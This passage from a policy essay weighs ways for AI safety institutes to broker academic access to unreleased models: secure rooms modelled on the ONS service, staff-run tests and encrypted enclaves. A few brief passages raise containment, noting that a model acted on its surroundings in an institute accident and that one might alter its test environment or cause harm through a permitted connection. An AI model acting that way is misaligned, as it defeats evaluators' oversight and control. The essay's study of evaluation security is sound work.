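Many researchers use the service despite these rules. It had 868 current projects in July 2026, 254 of which had started in the previous 12 months. ADR UK, one of the service's funders, reports in *Office for National Statistics (ONS)* (2025) that more than 6,000 people had accreditation in 2025 and about 1,900 were actively using it. ADR UK also says researchers pay nothing for access because public money covers the cost.

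An institute could copy most of the procedure. It would vet the academic and the project, get the developer's agreement and book a terminal. The academic would talk to the model there while software recorded the session, then leave without any files. Staff would check anything the academic asked to take away before sending it.

The room would probably cost less than the staff needed to run it. If an institute had four terminals in use for 50 weeks a year, and each academic needed one for two weeks, it could host 100 projects a year. At half a day of staff time per visitor per week, supervision would take 100 staff days, nearly half of one full-time post. Vetting people and checking outputs would take more staff time, and running the model would add computing costs.

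A secure room suits exploratory research because the academic can follow up an odd reply at once. If the developer allowed it, a computer scientist could also view the model's internals there.

The design works badly for people who live far away or can't get any clearance the institute requires. It also can't stop an academic from remembering a sentence that gets round a safeguard, which is far easier to memorise than 10,000 company records.

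### Where the comparison with business records fails

ONS can often compel firms to supply their records. According to ONS, a business that it selects for a survey under the Statistics of Trade Act 1947 commits an offence if it doesn't reply. So a firm that dislikes a professor's paper can't retaliate by withholding next year's figures, whereas an AI developer could withhold its next model.

But parts of the Secure Research Service do depend on consent. The Department for Education and the Ministry of Justice share records through it and could refuse a project. Their cooperation is some evidence that voluntary sharing can work, though government departments, unlike AI companies, don't risk losing customers when a researcher finds something embarrassing.

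A model can act on its surroundings, unlike a table of company accounts, and one did in the UK institute's accident in July 2026. A secure room for models would therefore have to contain the model as well as the researcher, which is fairly easy when the model only answers questions and much harder when it needs tools.

Removing the sensitive part of a model can also remove what the academic wants to study. An economist can learn a lot from company records without the companies' names, but a biosecurity researcher would learn little about a model's dangers once its knowledge of biology was gone.

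Output checks would also be harder. Statisticians have established methods for judging whether a table could identify someone, but there is no agreed way to judge how much a transcript would help an attacker. Checks can be slow even for statistics. An older ONS newsletter reported recent average clearance times of close to 15 working days, which is longer than many tests of unreleased models. Delays would also matter more for this research, because a model may be out of date in a few months, while economists can still use business records from the 1990s.

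The UK institute would also have to finish securing its own test environment. In a post on 1 October 2026, AISI described recent security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained.

### Submitting a test for staff to run

Academics who know exactly what they want to test could instead send the institute their prompts and code for its staff to run.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a similar arrangement that the French video site Dailymotion tried in 2023. Outside researchers wanted to know whether the site's algorithm promoted sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion gave them mock data to write their code with, reviewed their proposal and let the finished code run on the real data. The researchers found no disproportionate promotion of highly suggestive videos. Because they never saw the underlying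 records, the project avoided an extensive legal review, but Dailymotion could have refused to let them study the question.

For example, a lecturer in public health might want to know whether an unreleased model's medical advice changes with the patient's described background. She could write 400 short cases, each ending with the question of whether to go to hospital that day. Each case would have five versions with identical symptoms. One would omit the patient's background, and the others would describe a retired lawyer, a farm worker, a recent immigrant and a man living in a hostel.

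In her proposal, she specifies in advance that the main comparison will be between how often the model recommends hospital for the man in the hostel and for the patient with no stated background. She also explains that the test can't wait because the developer could correct any unequal treatment of patients before anyone relies on the model's advice. The institute approves the project, and the developer agrees to the use of its model.

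She then writes the code with Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software, and tries it on an open-weight model. A second language model will mark the answers, so doctors on her team mark 300 of them by hand to check whether its marks match theirs.

An institute staff member reads the code, confirms that it needs no tools or internet access, and runs 50 prompts as a trial. The new model often responds with a question about how long the patient has had the symptoms instead of giving advice. The lecturer adds the missing detail to her cases and sends them back.

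The full test involves asking every version ten times, which produces 20,000 answers (400 × 5 × 10). At 1,000 tokens per answer and an illustrative £10 per million tokens, the computing costs £200. Five days of staff time would cost about £1,900 even at £85,000 a year, the bottom of the range in one of the institute's 2024 job notices.

Each version gets 4,000 answers, so for these 400 cases the standard error of the difference between two versions is at most 1.1 percentage points (√(2 × 0.25 ÷ 4,000)). Chance would almost never produce a seven-point gap, such as a hypothetical result in which the model recommends hospital 62% of the time when the patient has no stated background and 55% of the time for the man in the hostel.

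Before the table leaves the institute, two members of staff check it for dangerous text and anything that reveals how the model works. OpenSAFELY, a service for analysing patient records, also uses two checkers, according to its *"Safe Outputs" and requesting release of files from the Level 4 Server*. Medical advice of this kind is fairly harmless, so the institute also releases 200 sample answers. The developer receives the table at the same time and has 30 days to fix the problem before the lecturer publishes, but it can't change her numbers.

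She now knows that the advice differs but not why. The model may be treating a man in a hostel as unable to travel, or rating his symptoms as less serious. To find out, she needs new prompts, but another three weeks of reviews could take her past the release date. Unlike a researcher studying a hidden danger, she could then continue with the public product, because her test doesn't require a model with its safeguards off.

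She also has to trust the staff to run her code correctly and to choose projects fairly. Unequal medical advice has little to do with national security, so a busy institute might put a hacking test ahead of her project. Still, Hurel and colleagues rate sending prompts and receiving results among the less risky kinds of access, and here the academic has no login that someone could steal.

### A system that hides each side's secrets

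Staff at the institute can read the lecturer's prompts, and the developer may be able to as well. This wouldn't matter much for a test of medical advice, but it would for a biology test containing secret information about weapons. A secure enclave could solve the problem. This protected part of a computer encrypts everything in its memory, so even the company that owns the machine can't read it. It also produces a signed certificate identifying the software it is running, which both sides can check before they send it anything.

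OpenMined, the non-profit that now works with the US centre, tried this in 2024 with staff from the UK institute and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the test used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's own, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential questions.

Each side first supplied a fake version of its material, so a researcher could write the test without seeing the real model or questions. Both sides then read and approved the code. The enclave received the model and the questions over encrypted connections, ran only the approved code and sent the results to the researcher who had started the test. It then shut down and erased the remaining data.

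The design kept the model's weights secret from the institute and the questions secret from Anthropic. But Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code, and the researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a developer with a new model would usually want to hide.

Beers and Toner report a running time of under two hours once the model and questions were in the enclave. By OpenMined's own account, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Neither figure is much help in estimating the time for a real evaluation, which would put thousands of questions to a far larger model.

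Model size is the main unsolved problem. The trial used Nvidia's H100 processor, which commonly has 80 gigabytes of memory. Even at one byte per parameter, the weights alone of a trillion-parameter model would take up about 1,000 gigabytes, which would require 13 of these processors. The processors would have to exchange data constantly, and the timing of those exchanges could reveal something about the model's design. Beers and Toner think that the foundational research is complete and that scaling up is now an engineering job. OpenMined's own list of future work gives less reason for optimism, because it includes research on these timing leaks.

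A second trial, announced in August 2026, protected real secrets on both sides. The Singapore institute and AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, each tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with private prompts. The Singapore institute used its prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the 2024 trial hadn't reached this milestone.

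The developer benefits too. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) argue in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that people have more reason to trust a model's score if the developer can show that it never had the test.

The second trial still used only one H100 and a small model already on sale. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), most of whose authors work for Google or OpenMined, also describes gaps in the trial's protection. Hidden code is supposed to use only approved functions that can't send data out of the enclave. Google couldn't rewrite all of its code that way in time, and AVERI accepted the arrangement anyway. Google also supplied the cloud computers and the service that checked the certificates, so the evaluators had to trust the company whose model they were testing.

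One side hires and pays for the computer, and encryption adds less than 5% to the computing needed. Developing the system costs far more. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, recommended $10.9 million over two years for OpenMined's work on enclaves and model evaluations, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation*. The two-year total is roughly the US centre's budget for one year.

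Enclaves work best for fixed tests whose questions must stay secret. They are poor for exploration because both sides have to approve the code before it runs and, as Charnock and colleagues note, everyone has to be online at once. The certificate proves which software ran, but a developer could still supply a different model from the one it sells, so someone has to confirm that the weights belong to the right product. Encryption also doesn't make the results safe to publish, so someone has to check them for dangerous material, such as a recipe for a toxin.

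An enclave might help contain a model that acts on its surroundings. Trask, Messing and colleagues speculate that if a model altered its own test environment, the certificate would no longer match and the system would stop. But they haven't tested this, and a model can do harm through a permitted internet connection without altering that environment.

### Who wants the institutes to do this?

Proposals for researcher access mostly ask developers to deal with researchers directly. An Oxford study, *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, recommends a "research API", a special connection through which outsiders could study closed models. In interviews for the study, AI researchers' access needs varied greatly by subject, which suggests that none of the three designs would suit everyone. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen,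 2024) includes AI safety institutes in its survey of emerging policy but doesn't set out a plan for them to broker access.

Beers and Toner come closer to giving a public body this role. They want the law to support important research that a model's owner would rather refuse. They cite an American social media bill under which the National Science Foundation would vet research projects, and companies would then have to give the researchers internal information. An AI institute could vet projects in the same way, with or without the power to compel developers to cooperate.

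Some of these writers would rather not rely on governments, though none objects specifically to academics getting access through an institute. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to examine developers, partly because governments may lack the expertise, capacity and agility. *AI Governance* (2026), published by the Technology Policy Institute, warns that bodies inside government are politically fragile, citing the US institute as an example. It proposes a separate centre with about 14 scholars and $12 million a year, which would study companies' incentives and wouldn't need access to their models.

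AVERI's test of Gemini shows that an outside organisation can arrange a test with a developer without going through a government institute. Most universities would find this harder, because each would have to negotiate with every developer separately. Trask, Messing and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now delay these tests more than computing does. An institute that already has agreements with several developers could negotiate one set of terms with each and use those terms for many academics.
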